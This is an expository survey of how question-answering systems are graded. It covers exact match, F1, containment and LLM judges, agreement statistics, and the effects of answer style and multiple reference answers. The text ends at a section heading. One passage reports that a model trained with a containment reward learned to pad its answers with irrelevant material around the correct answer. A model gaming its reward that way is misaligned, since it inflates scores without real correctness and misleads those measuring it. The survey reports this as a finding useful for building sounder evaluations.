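# How well question-answering evaluators cope with different answer styles and with one or several correct reference answers

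## How answers are graded against references

In question answering, a branch of natural language processing, a system receives a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, each stored with one or more answers that the benchmark's makers consider correct. Grading a system means deciding, often for thousands of questions, whether its answer amounts to the stored one. People do this well but are slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use an automatic procedure, and any mistakes it makes carry over into the benchmark score.

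The stored answers are called reference answers (also gold or ground-truth answers), and all the reference answers for one question form its reference set. The answer under evaluation is the candidate answer, and any procedure that grades it is an evaluator. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write the grading step for a language model as

$$v_i = \text{LLM}(q_i, r_i, c_i)$$

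where $q_i$ is a question, $r_i$ its reference answer, $c_i$ the candidate and $v_i$ the verdict. They assume a single reference per question for simplicity, while noting that some benchmarks have several. Without that assumption the general form is $v = E(q, R, c)$, with $R$ the whole reference set and $E$ any evaluator at all. The verdict may be "correct" or "incorrect", or it may be a number such as 0.7, which only becomes a verdict once someone picks a threshold.

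To test an evaluator, researchers usually have people grade a sample of the same candidate answers, using the same questions and references, and measure how often the evaluator's verdicts match the human ones.

Three families of evaluator are relevant here. They correspond roughly to the lexical, semantic and LLM-based groups into which *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024) sorts the automatic methods it surveys. Word-overlap scores compare the strings, for example by counting the words that the candidate answer and the reference share. Equivalence classifiers are models trained on labelled examples to predict whether a candidate and a reference mean the same thing, given the question. LLM judges are general-purpose large language models that receive the question, reference, candidate and marking instructions in a prompt and write a verdict.

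### Answer styles and reference sets

Suppose the question is "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" and the reference is "George Eliot". One system answers "George Eliot", another "The author of *Middlemarch* is George Eliot, the pen name of Mary Ann Evans", and a third "I think it was George Eliot, but I'm not certain." All three name the same author, but they differ in answer style, meaning their length, added detail and hedging. Answer style varies mainly between systems, but also with the prompt a system receives.

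Reference sets vary between datasets, and sometimes between questions in the same dataset. There are four kinds, shown here with invented questions.

| Kind of reference set | Question | Stored answers | What a correct candidate must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | What is the chemical symbol for tungsten? | W | That answer |
| Surface variants | Which US president died in Dallas in 1963? | John F. Kennedy; JFK; Jack Kennedy | The one answer, in any wording |
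| Any-of | Name a country that borders Switzerland. | France; Germany; Italy; Austria; Liechtenstein | At least one of the five |
| All-of | Which countries border Switzerland? | France; Germany; Italy; Austria; Liechtenstein | All five |

The any-of and all-of questions have the same stored list. An evaluator that sees only the list and the candidate "France" cannot determine whether to accept it, because that information is in the question's wording or the dataset's documentation. Sometimes the wording is ambiguous too, as in "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?", which Srivastava and Memon cite from a dataset of ambiguous questions. Charles X reigned until 2 August and Louis-Philippe from 9 August. That dataset requires a long answer covering both kings, but a different benchmark could reasonably accept either one.

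An evaluator built for terse answers and single references can grade less reliably when answers are written in a different style or when a question has several correct reference answers. In *Multi-Agent LLM Judge*, Cao, Driouich and colleagues (2025) give both problems as reasons why existing LLM judges generalise poorly.

### False rejections and false acceptances

An evaluator can mark a correct candidate answer wrong (a false rejection) or a wrong one correct (a false acceptance). The published human checks for two recent benchmarks are detailed enough to show both errors. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tests answers to questions about statutes, and *AMA-Bench* (2026) tests the memory of AI agents over long tasks. Both use an LLM judge. The last two AMA-Bench cells in the table's four-way split were calculated by subtraction from its reported accuracy of 92.67% on 300 answers.

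| Share of all answers | *Beyond Case Law* | *AMA-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and humans both accept | 61.2% | 63.3% |
| False acceptance | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| False rejection | 10.8% | 5.0% |
| Judge and humans both reject | 27.1% | 29.3% |
| Score according to the judge | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Score according to humans | 72.0% | 68.3% |

The legal judge rejects 15% of the answers that humans consider correct and accepts only 3% of those they consider wrong, so its benchmark score is ten points too low. The AMA-Bench judge has an error rate of about 7% in each direction. These errors partly cancel, so its overall score is within three points of the human score even though 22 of its verdicts are wrong.

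A uniformly strict evaluator does limited harm if the aim is to find the better system. The harm is greater when strictness depends on style. Suppose an evaluator rejects 5% of the correct answers from a terse system and 40% of those from a chatty one. It will rank the terse system higher even if the chatty one answers considerably more questions correctly. An error rate averaged over both systems would hide this difference in strictness.

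### What counts as correct

*Beyond Case Law* attributes the judge's excess strictness to answers that are consistent with the facts but underspecified, which the judge marks incorrect and a human rater would accept. Whether the judge is wrong to reject them depends on the marking rule, and several rules are in use.

For the question "When did the Berlin Wall fall?", the reference answer might be "9 November 1989". A candidate answer might be vaguer ("1989"), add a true detail ("9 November 1989, a Thursday"), or add a false one ("9 November 1989, when Helmut Schmidt was chancellor"; the chancellor was Helmut Kohl). A grading rule has to specify which of these answers count as correct.

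Published rules disagree most about the false statement in the Schmidt answer. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) limits correctness to the part of the response that directly addresses the user's question, and covers everything else under a separate heading. By that rule the answer is correct. *SciEGQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about scientific documents, requires judges to reject any response that introduces "a substantive error". The same answer is probably incorrect under this rule, though "substantive" is open to interpretation. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues also instruct human graders to reject false additions, as well as vague answers.

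SciEGQA's prompt deals with vague answers by rejecting responses that "omit required information", so the judge must decide whether the day and month were required. Another option is to give partial credit. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), annotators gave 1 for an answer that fully addressed the question, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for failure or factual conflict. A rule must also deal with systems that decline to answer. For SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) follows the official protocol, which has a third label, "Not Attempted", alongside "Correct" and "Incorrect".

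When two papers report different error rates for similar evaluators, some of the gap may come from the rules their human graders followed.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is accuracy against human labels, the share of candidate answers on which the evaluator and the humans give the same verdict. But accuracy depends on how many of the candidates are correct. If 80% are, an evaluator that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 0.80.

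Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement one would expect if both graders handed out verdicts at random, each at their own usual rate. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Han and colleagues use the customary Landis and Koch scale, which calls 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". SciEGQA gives a handy pair of figures. A majority vote of five LLM judges matched human verdicts on 184 of 200 answers, which is an accuracy of 0.92 and a kappa of 0.802. Working backwards, chance agreement was about 0.60. Of the 0.40 that was left to earn, the judges earned 0.32. The same arithmetic on the table above gives a kappa of about 0.74 for the legal judge and 0.83 for the AMA-Bench one.

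Thakur and colleagues prefer Scott's pi to Cohen's kappa. The two measures have the same formula, but Cohen's kappa computes $p_e$ from each grader's own rate of saying "correct", while Scott's pi uses the two graders' pooled rate. Using separate rates lets a systematic difference in strictness affect the chance term, although that difference is part of what one wants to measure. The objection seems right in principle, but in practice it often changes little. On the legal judge's figures, the two measures differ only in the third decimal place. Correcting for chance at all matters much more. Llama-3 8B, one of the judges in Thakur and colleagues' study, agreed with humans on well over 80% of answers but had a Scott's pi of only 0.59.

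Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two graders and is read the same way. Papers mostly use it to report how well human graders agree with each other. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness*, two annotators from a group of four graduate students graded each of 1,200 answers, and a third settled any disagreement by majority vote. The annotators agreed 92.42% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.764. The kappa is much lower than the raw agreement because 961 of the 1,200 answers were correct, so two people guessing at those odds would agree about 68% of the time.

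That kappa also shows that human verdicts are an imperfect standard. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when raters disagree, pooling their labels into one often makes LLM judges appear to match or surpass humans. Its tasks were code summaries and commit messages. The effect is probably smaller for factual questions, which leave less room for opinion, but it can be expected where answers are vague or debatable.

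The area under the ROC curve suits evaluators that return a score instead of a verdict. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Computing it conveniently requires no threshold, but users who need one must then find it another way, even when the value is high.

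Kendall's tau measures how closely an evaluator's ordering of answers matches the human ordering. To calculate it, researchers count the pairs of answers that the evaluator and the humans order the same way, subtract the pairs they order differently, and rescale the result. A tau of 1 means the orderings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. Human verdicts take only two values, so most pairs are tied, and researchers use tau-b, a variant that adjusts for ties.

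The adjustment also lowers tau-b for an evaluator that makes distinctions the human labels lack. On the 1,200 answers just described, a yes/no evaluator that is always right gets a tau-b of 1. An evaluator that gives every answer a different score can reach only about 0.57, even if it places every correct answer above every wrong one. Tau-b is therefore a poor basis for comparing a finely graded score with a yes/no judge.

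Neither of these two measures detects an evaluator that is consistently harsh, and neither does ordinary correlation. Han and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical judge that scores everything 0.3 points below the human graders. Its correlation with them is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45.

### Four datasets

Much of the evidence comes from four datasets, whose reference sets differ a good deal.

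*Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, presents a dataset of real queries to the Google search engine. Annotators saw each query with a Wikipedia page and marked a passage containing the answer and, where possible, a short answer inside it, which could be one entity or several. Five annotators did this independently for each development and test question, so a question can have several references, which may be rewordings of one answer, different answers, or pieces of a list. Kwiatkowski and colleagues observe that there is often "genuine ambiguity" about whether an answer is acceptable, and the four experts who reviewed the annotations could label them "Correct (but debatable)". The short answers had a precision of 84%, so some of the references are themselves doubtful. Most work on answering without a given page uses NQ-Open, a reduced version of the dataset that keeps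 only questions with answers of at most five tokens (words or word pieces).

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), the standard example of surface variants, collected about 95,000 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. In a sample of 200, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. For these, the evaluation accepts any alias that Wikipedia lists, such as "SM Gavaskar" or "Sunny gavaskar" for the cricketer Sunil Gavaskar. Numbers and free-form phrases have a single reference. Joshi and colleagues also checked 100 predictions that had been counted as errors and found that 3 were valid answers missing from the key, 3 had a wrong reference, and another 12 were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars".

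For HotpotQA, crowd workers saw several Wikipedia documents and wrote questions that require combining information from them. TopiOCQA consists of conversations, so a question may make sense only given the earlier turns. Some of its questions, such as "what was the watergate scandal?", ask for an explanation.

Reference answers average 2.16 words in Natural Questions, 2.46 in HotpotQA and 10.98 in TopiOCQA, according to *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness*. Chat models answer in sentences. One HotpotQA question asks at which theatre the composer and lyricist of the musical *Big Fish* is a resident artist, and the reference is "Ars Nova Theater". Alpaca, an instruction-following model from 2023, answered with a sentence that named the composer, the theatre and the city. Human annotators marked it correct, although 21 of its 24 words are not in the reference.

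## Word-overlap scores and answer length

Word-overlap scores are the simplest of the three families of evaluator and take the least computation. They need no trained model, and anyone can recompute one by hand. Researchers designed the usual ones for extractive question answering, in which a system copies its answer from a given passage and so has little freedom over wording. *SQuAD* (2016), an extractive benchmark with about 100,000 questions, set the conventions that most later work follows. *BOS Summary* (2026) still applies them to a benchmark of conversational questions.

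### Normalisation and formulas

Before comparing two strings, the evaluator normalises both. The official SQuAD script, which Hugging Face hosts, does this in four steps:

1. change all letters to lower case;
2. delete punctuation marks;
3. remove the words "a", "an" and "the";
4. collapse repeated spaces into one.

The scoring script lowercases answers and removes punctuation and articles, so "The Eiffel Tower." and "eiffel tower" become the same string. These rules are crude and can make different answers match or equivalent answers differ. Deleting punctuation turns "1.5" into "15", and removing articles turns "hepatitis A" into "hepatitis". But "0" and "zero" stay different, and *Quasar* (2017) reports that its human testers lost marks for typing "0". The rules also assume English. The official evaluation for MKQA, a multilingual benchmark, also removes Spanish and Arabic articles and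 splits Chinese and Japanese text into characters. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) warns that F1 scores in Chinese and Japanese are not comparable with those in the other languages.

Exact match (EM) is 1 if the two normalised strings are identical and 0 otherwise. The other scores count tokens, which here means the words left after normalisation. Let the candidate have $n$ tokens and the reference $r$. The number they share is

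$$o = \sum_w \min(n_w, r_w)$$

where $n_w$ and $r_w$ are the number of times the word $w$ occurs in each. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{o}{n}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{o}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2o}{n+r}$$

Precision is the share of the candidate answer's words that appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is 0 if the two answers have no words in common. None of the three scores depends on word order.

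Containment match is 1 if the whole normalised reference appears as an unbroken string inside the candidate. It has several names, including "cover exact match" in *R1-Searcher* (2025). A candidate that passes exact match always passes containment. A candidate that contains the reference as whole words always has a recall of 1, but a candidate with a recall of 1 can fail containment because the reference words may be scattered or in a different order.

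If a question has several references, the script scores the answer against each one and keeps the highest score. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

ROUGE, from summarisation, and BLEU, from machine translation, are related scores. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L replaces $o$ with the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. BLEU measures the precision of short word sequences and penalises candidates that are too short. Both scores fall as a correct answer gets longer, for the same reason that F1 does.

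### The length penalty

Suppose a candidate contains every token of the reference along with some others. Then $o = r$, recall is 1, precision is $r/n$, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{r+n} = \frac{2}{1 + n/r}$$

When a candidate answer contains the full reference, its F1 depends only on its length relative to the reference. A candidate twice as long as the reference scores 0.67, one three times as long scores 0.5, and one nine times as long scores 0.2. If an F1 of 0.5 or more counts as correct, such a candidate can be at most three times as long as the reference. For the two-word references typical of Natural Questions, the limit is about six words.

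*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness* illustrates this with the question "Where are One Direction from?" and the reference "London, England". The sentence "One Direction are from London, England" has six tokens, two of which match the reference, so its F1 is 4/8. The table adds some invented candidate answers.

| Candidate | Tokens | EM | F1 | Recall | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, England | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
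| London | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One Direction are from London, England | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 |
| One Direction, the pop group formed on The X Factor in 2010, are from London, England | 14 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Manchester, England | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The wrong answer in the last row, "Manchester, England", scores the same as the six-word sentence and higher than the longer one, so no F1 threshold would accept all the correct answers here and reject the wrong one.

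People incur the penalty too. On SQuAD, humans scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 when one annotator's answer was scored against the other annotators' answers. Most mismatches came from optional words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". A chat model would probably score much worse, because it composes its own sentence, while the annotators all selected text from the same passage.

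### Comparison with human verdicts

The human evaluation in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness* covered 1,200 responses from four instruction-following models (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2). Each model answered 100 questions from each of three datasets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TopiOCQA. The models received retrieved passages with every question, and the sample included only questions whose passages contained the answer. This is partly why humans accepted so many of the responses.

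| Evaluator | Mean score on the 961 correct responses | Mean score on the 239 wrong responses | Kendall's tau-b with human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

Exact match accepted 22% of the correct responses and only one of the wrong ones, so almost all its errors are false rejections. F1 is more lenient on average, but the median correct response scored 0.33, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject at least half of them. Recall gives most correct responses full marks, but it also gives wrong ones 0.23 on average because they often share a word or two with the reference, as "Manchester, England" does.

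Tau-b puts finely graded scores at a disadvantage, so a fair comparison is limited to exact match, containment and the GPT-4 judge, which all give yes/no verdicts. Containment has a tau-b of 0.53, so ignoring the extra words in an answer closes more than half the gap between exact match and GPT-4.

To find out why F1 fails, the annotators' verdicts were the starting point for a closer look at 448 responses that humans had accepted and F1 had scored at 0.3 or less. They fall into these categories:

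| Reason for the low score | Example |
|---|---|
| More elaborate answer | "yes" and "yes, he is member of the band" |
| Another name for the same entity | "John F Kennedy" and "John Kennedy" |
| Synonym | "Indian nationality" and "from India" |
| Another notation | "4 seasons" and "four seasons" |
| Ambiguous question | Who won NFL coach of the year? (No year given) |
| Different level of detail | "August 25, 1939" and "1939" |
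| Incomplete references | A question about a film's cast, or an open-ended one such as "What was the Watergate scandal?" |
| One list item per reference | The question asks for all the states in a region, and each reference names one state |
| Acceptable subset | The reference lists five or six songs, and the response names one or two |

More elaborate answers make up 61% of the cases, and recall handles most of them. Open-ended questions are next at 11%. Recall helps little with these, because a good explanation of Watergate may share hardly any words with the reference answer. Open-ended questions were also the most common source of error for the GPT-4 judge. Most of the remaining categories concern which answers the reference set contains, and changing the overlap formula cannot make up for a missing reference.

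The choice of score can reverse a ranking. FiD, a much smaller model, is fine-tuned separately on each dataset, so it learns to answer in the style of the references. On Natural Questions it scored 46.6% on exact match against 1.4% for GPT-3.5. On recall, GPT-3.5 led by 58.0% to 54.5%, and it led by about six points on each of the other two datasets. This doesn't establish that GPT-3.5 was the better system, because the human graders saw no FiD answers and some of its lead may come from length. Adding words to an answer can raise its recall but never lower it. Still, the 45-point deficit on exact match was clearly very weak evidence of which system knew more. Kamalloo and colleagues (2023), whose error categories the study adapted, had found a similar gap between measures for a single model, which scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement.

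### Changing the style and keeping the model

Comparing different models leaves some doubt about whether style or knowledge explains the difference in scores. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, removed much of this doubt by using one model, GPT-4o-mini, and changing only the instruction on how to answer. They tested it on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long personal conversations, and gave it the conversations as context.

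| Answering prompt | F1 on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
| Prompt from the paper on SimpleMem, a memory system | 18.7 |
| Prompt from the LoCoMo paper | 36.1 |
| Prompt asking for terse answers | 52.9 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the whole 34-point swing to verbosity. They do not report how many answers were correct under each prompt, so some of the swing could reflect real changes in the answers. But the length formula makes their explanation plausible. If the terse answers were as long as the references, making them 4.7 times as long would lower F1 from 52.9 to 18.7 with no change in correctness. For comparison, the ten existing methods they tested on LoCoMo spanned 21.5 points under an LLM judge. A memory system's published F1 therefore means little unless the answering prompt is known, and F1 cannot be used to compare two systems that used different prompts.

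F1 scores can also depend on the implementation. Chen and colleagues give "The country is Sweden" a score of 0.40 against the reference "Sweden", but the SQuAD script would give it 0.50 because it drops "The".

In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) measured correctness separately from word overlap. They trained a question-answering model by reinforcement learning, using another model's verdicts as the reward, and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade its answers to 3,000 test questions. With the weakest reward model, average answer length rose from 2.6 to 5.5 words. Exact match fell from 32.5% to 9.6% and F1 from 39.5% to 29.1%, but the share of answers graded correct barely changed, from 37.0% to 37.5%. With the strongest reward model, the share graded correct rose by 15 points to 52.1%, while exact match stayed almost the same, at 32.2%. In both cases, exact match failed to reflect how correctness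 had changed. The grader is a language model, but it passed some sensible checks. For instance, it accepted all 9,144 answers that matched a reference exactly and rejected all 499 answers that Gan and colleagues had moved to the wrong question.

One remedy is to have the system mark its final answer and to grade only that part. *BOS Summary* does this for models that reason before answering, by taking the text after "Answer:". Extracting the answer by pattern matching also misses some correct answers, and the extracted text may still be wordier than the reference.

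### Short answers in the wrong form

Telling a model to be brief does not fully solve the problem either. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) told six models to answer questions about images, a task called visual question answering (VQA), with a single word or phrase. One model, asked to name the airline in a photograph, answered "Air France". The reference was "Airfrance", so the benchmark marked the answer wrong. SQuAD's F1 would also be 0, since the two strings share no token.

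Ye and colleagues ran the models on six benchmarks with each benchmark's usual automatic scorer. Some of these scorers are more lenient than exact match. ANLS gives credit for similar spelling, and the chart benchmarks allow a 5% error in numbers. An LLM judge then reviewed about 37,000 answers that the scorers had marked as errors. Humans also reviewed a sample of 570 of these answers. They accepted 97.6% of the answers that the judge accepted, and the judge accepted 95.5% of the answers that they accepted. The table covers the four open-weight models.

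| Benchmark | Share of official errors that were acceptable answers | Average gain in score after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA (text in photographs) | 28–48% | 9.2 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 21–32% | 4.9 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 19–46% | 2.4 |
| InfographicVQA | 7–9% | 2.5 |
| ChartQA, questions by humans | 7–14% | 2.8 |
| ChartQA, machine-generated questions | 0–4% | 0.2 |

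The kind of answer explains much of the variation. Among rejected answers, 36% of those consisting of text read off the image were acceptable, compared with 39% of those with several parts and 21% of numbers, dates and yes/no answers. There are fewer acceptable ways to write a count than to write the text of a shop sign.

The corrections changed the order of the four models only slightly, swapping one pair of neighbours on each of two benchmarks. But on ST-VQA the average correction was 9.2 points, while the smallest gap between neighbouring models was 1.4. False rejections matter more as systems improve, because they can make up most of the errors that remain. For example, the official scorer marked nine of GPT-5.4's 200 DocVQA answers wrong, and seven of those nine were acceptable, though nine is a very small sample. The judge examined only rejected answers, so the audit could raise scores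 but not lower them, and it provides no estimate of false acceptances.

Harmless changes to the prompt also flipped verdicts on individual questions. Averaged over seven rewordings, 1.8% to 29.4% of verdicts flipped, depending on the benchmark and which of two models answered. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that some of these flips must reflect different answers, not just different wording.

They also tried to improve the scoring with fixed string rules. Stripping wrappers such as "The answer is" from the model's output added only 0.26 points to the overall score. Accepting more forms of the reference answers added 1.06, and doing both added 1.34. The combination recovered only 17% of the false rejections that the judge had found. Most of the rest required recognizing paraphrases and aliases, which string rules cannot do.

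Regional conventions cause the same kind of mismatch on a smaller scale. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) took answers that earned full marks on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and changed only the spelling ("color" to "colour") or the order of a written date. Exact match fell from 100% to 33.3% and F1 from 100% to 77.2%. There were only 12 pairs of answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop in exact match runs from 36 to 92 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, though its cause is clear. The spelling changes lowered F1 by 45.7 points on average, because a respelled word counts as a different token, while reordering the dates did not lower F1 at all. In the 11 text benchmarks that Nayeem and Rafiei surveyed, American-centred conventions made up between 62% and 94% of detectable conventions, so users of other varieties of English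 are more likely to lose points this way.

A scorer can be less sensitive to answer style if it also compares the candidate with wrong answers. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, has both correct and incorrect references, and its BLEU and ROUGE scorers check which kind the candidate resembles more. On 33 answers with similar changes of convention, the average BLEU similarity to the closest correct reference fell from 97.0 to 69.2, but the share of answers that BLEU counted as correct stayed at 97.0%. The changes did not make the answers more similar to the incorrect references.

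### What recall and containment give up

Recall and containment don't penalize long answers because they don't count the words around the reference, but those words sometimes change the answer. Here are five more invented candidate answers to the One Direction question.

| Candidate | Recall | Containment | What a reader would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Direction are not from London, England | 1.00 | 1 | It denies the reference answer |
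| Either London, England, or Dublin, Ireland | 1.00 | 1 | It hedges between two answers |
| London, England, where they formed in 1962 | 1.00 | 1 | It adds a false date |
| England, mainly London | 1.00 | 0 | It is correct, in another order |
| England's capital, London | 0.50 | 0 | It is correct, but "England's" becomes "englands" |

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness* acknowledges the weakness with negation but points out that question-answering systems seldom reply in the negative. The risk seems small for short answers. Gan and colleagues looked at answers from their best training run that contained the reference plus extra words. Their grader accepted 95.6% of these and labelled only 1.2% as hedged. However, those answers were a few words long, and a paragraph has more room for wording that negates or hedges the reference answer.

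*R1-Searcher* scores each system both by containment and by a GPT-4o-mini judge. One of the systems, IRCoT, alternates between searching and writing out its reasoning. Its GPT-4o-mini version scored 49.2% by containment but 11.4% by the judge on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. At least 37.8% of its answers therefore contained the reference but failed with the judge. There are no human labels to show which score is more accurate, but containment could be too generous here because a chain of reasoning mentions many names. For some of the benchmark's questions, the reference is also one of two names given in the question, so a response that only restates the question passes. Another system, Self-Ask, shows the opposite gap on the same benchmark, with 33.6% by containment and 47.8% by the judge. Containment still rejects correct answers that are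 worded differently from the reference.

Very short references can also cause false matches if the evaluator searches for a plain string. For example, the reference "W" (for tungsten) occurs in "I don't know". Matching whole words prevents this. Ye and colleagues used whole-word containment as a rough check in their audit and also required references to be longer than three characters, which is safer but excludes answers like "W".

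The same formulas also serve as rewards in training, so systems can learn to exploit a lenient score. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares rewards based on exact match and on F1. When *R1-Searcher* used containment as the reward, the model often produced long responses that included the correct answer among irrelevant material. Exact match was too strict to work well as a reward. It led to an average containment score of 39.7% across three benchmarks, compared with 59.5% for the containment reward and 60.6% for F1. F1's length penalty is a nuisance in grading, but it has some use in training because it lowers the reward for padded answers.

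The two lenient scores, recall and containment, treat word order differently. If the reference is "9 November 1989" and the candidate is "November 9, 1989", recall is 1, but containment is 0 because the reference does not appear in the candidate as an unbroken string. The all-digit form "9/11/1989" scores 0 on both, since deleting the slashes leaves the single token "9111989". Ignoring word order, as recall does, can also give full marks to a wrong answer. For example, "Italy beat Brazil" gets full recall, and even full F1, against the reference "Brazil beat Italy". For dates, a more targeted fix is to keep containment and store each acceptable form as a separate reference.

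## Several wordings of one correct answer

Storing "9 November 1989" and "November 9, 1989" as separate references works because only the best match counts. For a candidate $c$, a reference set $R$ and any score $s$ that compares two strings, the rule is

$$S(c, R) = \max_{r \in R} s(c, r)$$

The rule is still the norm a decade after *SQuAD*. *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026), for instance, uses it on TriviaQA and MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer.

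When an answer is scored by its best match among the references, adding a reference can raise the answer's score and the system's benchmark average or leave them unchanged, but it can never lower them. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) point out in *What's in a Name?* that listing every possible string as a reference would give every system a perfect score. A higher score after expansion is therefore no evidence of better grading. Expansion reduces false rejections but risks more false acceptances, so whether it improves grading depends on which strings are added.

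Suppose ten systems answer "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" and the evaluator uses containment match. Three answer "9 November 1989", three "November 9, 1989", two "10 November 1989" and two "13 August 1961", so six of the ten are correct.

| Reference set | Correct answers accepted (of 6) | Wrong answers accepted (of 4) | Right verdicts (of 10) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "9 November 1989" | 3 | 0 | 7 | 30% |
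| The same plus "November 9, 1989" | 6 | 0 | 10 | 60% |
| The same plus "1989" | 6 | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| The same plus "November 1989" | 3 | 2 | 5 | 50% |

Adding "November 9, 1989" fixes all three false rejections without introducing new errors. Adding "1989" also fixes them, but it lets in both answers that are a day late. Adding "November 1989" lets in the same two wrong answers and fixes none of the false rejections. It still moves the benchmark score closer to the true 60%, so anyone who checked only the score would think it had helped.

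Under exact match, neither of the vague references would have changed a verdict, because none of the ten answers consists of just those words. Short references are mainly a problem with containment, and they are common in reference sets. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) audits 169,615 training questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. About 16% have a reference of four characters or fewer, and 10% have a purely numeric one. Fewer than 5% have more than one reference.

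The rule also complicates comparisons with people. With $n$ references, an annotator's answer graded against the others, as on SQuAD, has $n-1$ chances to match, while a system's answer has $n$. Choi, He and colleagues (2018), in *QuAC*, and Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018), in *CoQA*, correct for this on two benchmarks of conversational questions, with five and four references per question. They leave out each reference in turn, take the maximum over the rest, and average the $n$ results. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the candidate's highest and second-highest scores, the average is

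$$b_1 - \frac{b_1 - b_2}{n}$$

because only one of the $n$ rounds omits the best-matching reference. With four references, an answer that copies one of them exactly and shares no words with the other three gets 0.75. A score computed this way is not comparable with one that uses the plain maximum.

An LLM judge can receive all the accepted aliases in one prompt. In *Return or Revise?* (2026), the judge decides whether the candidate is equivalent to any of them, with instructions to give no credit for broader or narrower answers. This method doesn't score the candidate against each alias separately and take the maximum, so adding aliases could hurt a candidate.

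### How much the number of references matters

In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) scored three systems on SQuAD's development set, first with one reference answer per question and then with all available references, three on average. They also had people judge whether answers that matched no reference were equivalent to a reference answer.

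| System | F1, one reference | F1, all references | Correct according to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 73.3 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 86.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 |
| Luke | 87.3 | 95.0 | 96.8 |

Adding two more wordings of the correct answer closed about three-quarters of the gap to the human figure. A seven-point difference between two published F1 scores could therefore come entirely from the number of references used. The systems' ranking stayed the same because all three gained nearly the same amount. But all three copy their answers from the passage, so their answer styles are similar. Systems with different styles can gain different amounts.

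Results for longer texts are more mixed. For chat replies, *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) found that the correlation between overlap scores and human ratings rose sharply up to three to five references and levelled off at about eight. *Evaluation of Question Generation Needs More References* (2023) used language models to write extra references for machine-generated questions, and the benefit levelled off at around five. It also found that adding ChatGPT's references raised BLEU by 0.23 for questions that humans had accepted and by 0.04 for questions they had rejected.

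In summarisation, *SQuALITY* (2022) found no benefit from additional references, and *References Matter* (2025) found a benefit on one dataset but not on another. In translation, *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) reports that BLEU tracked human judgement no better with several references than with one, but *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) reports consistent gains from using paraphrases written by a language model as extra references.

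*SQuALITY*'s explanation for its result is that a summary scored about the same against every reference, so the maximum was close to the average and added little information. Scores for short factual answers can vary much more between references. "JFK" scores 0 against "John F. Kennedy" and 1 against "JFK", so adding one reference can change the verdict.

### Annotators and knowledge bases

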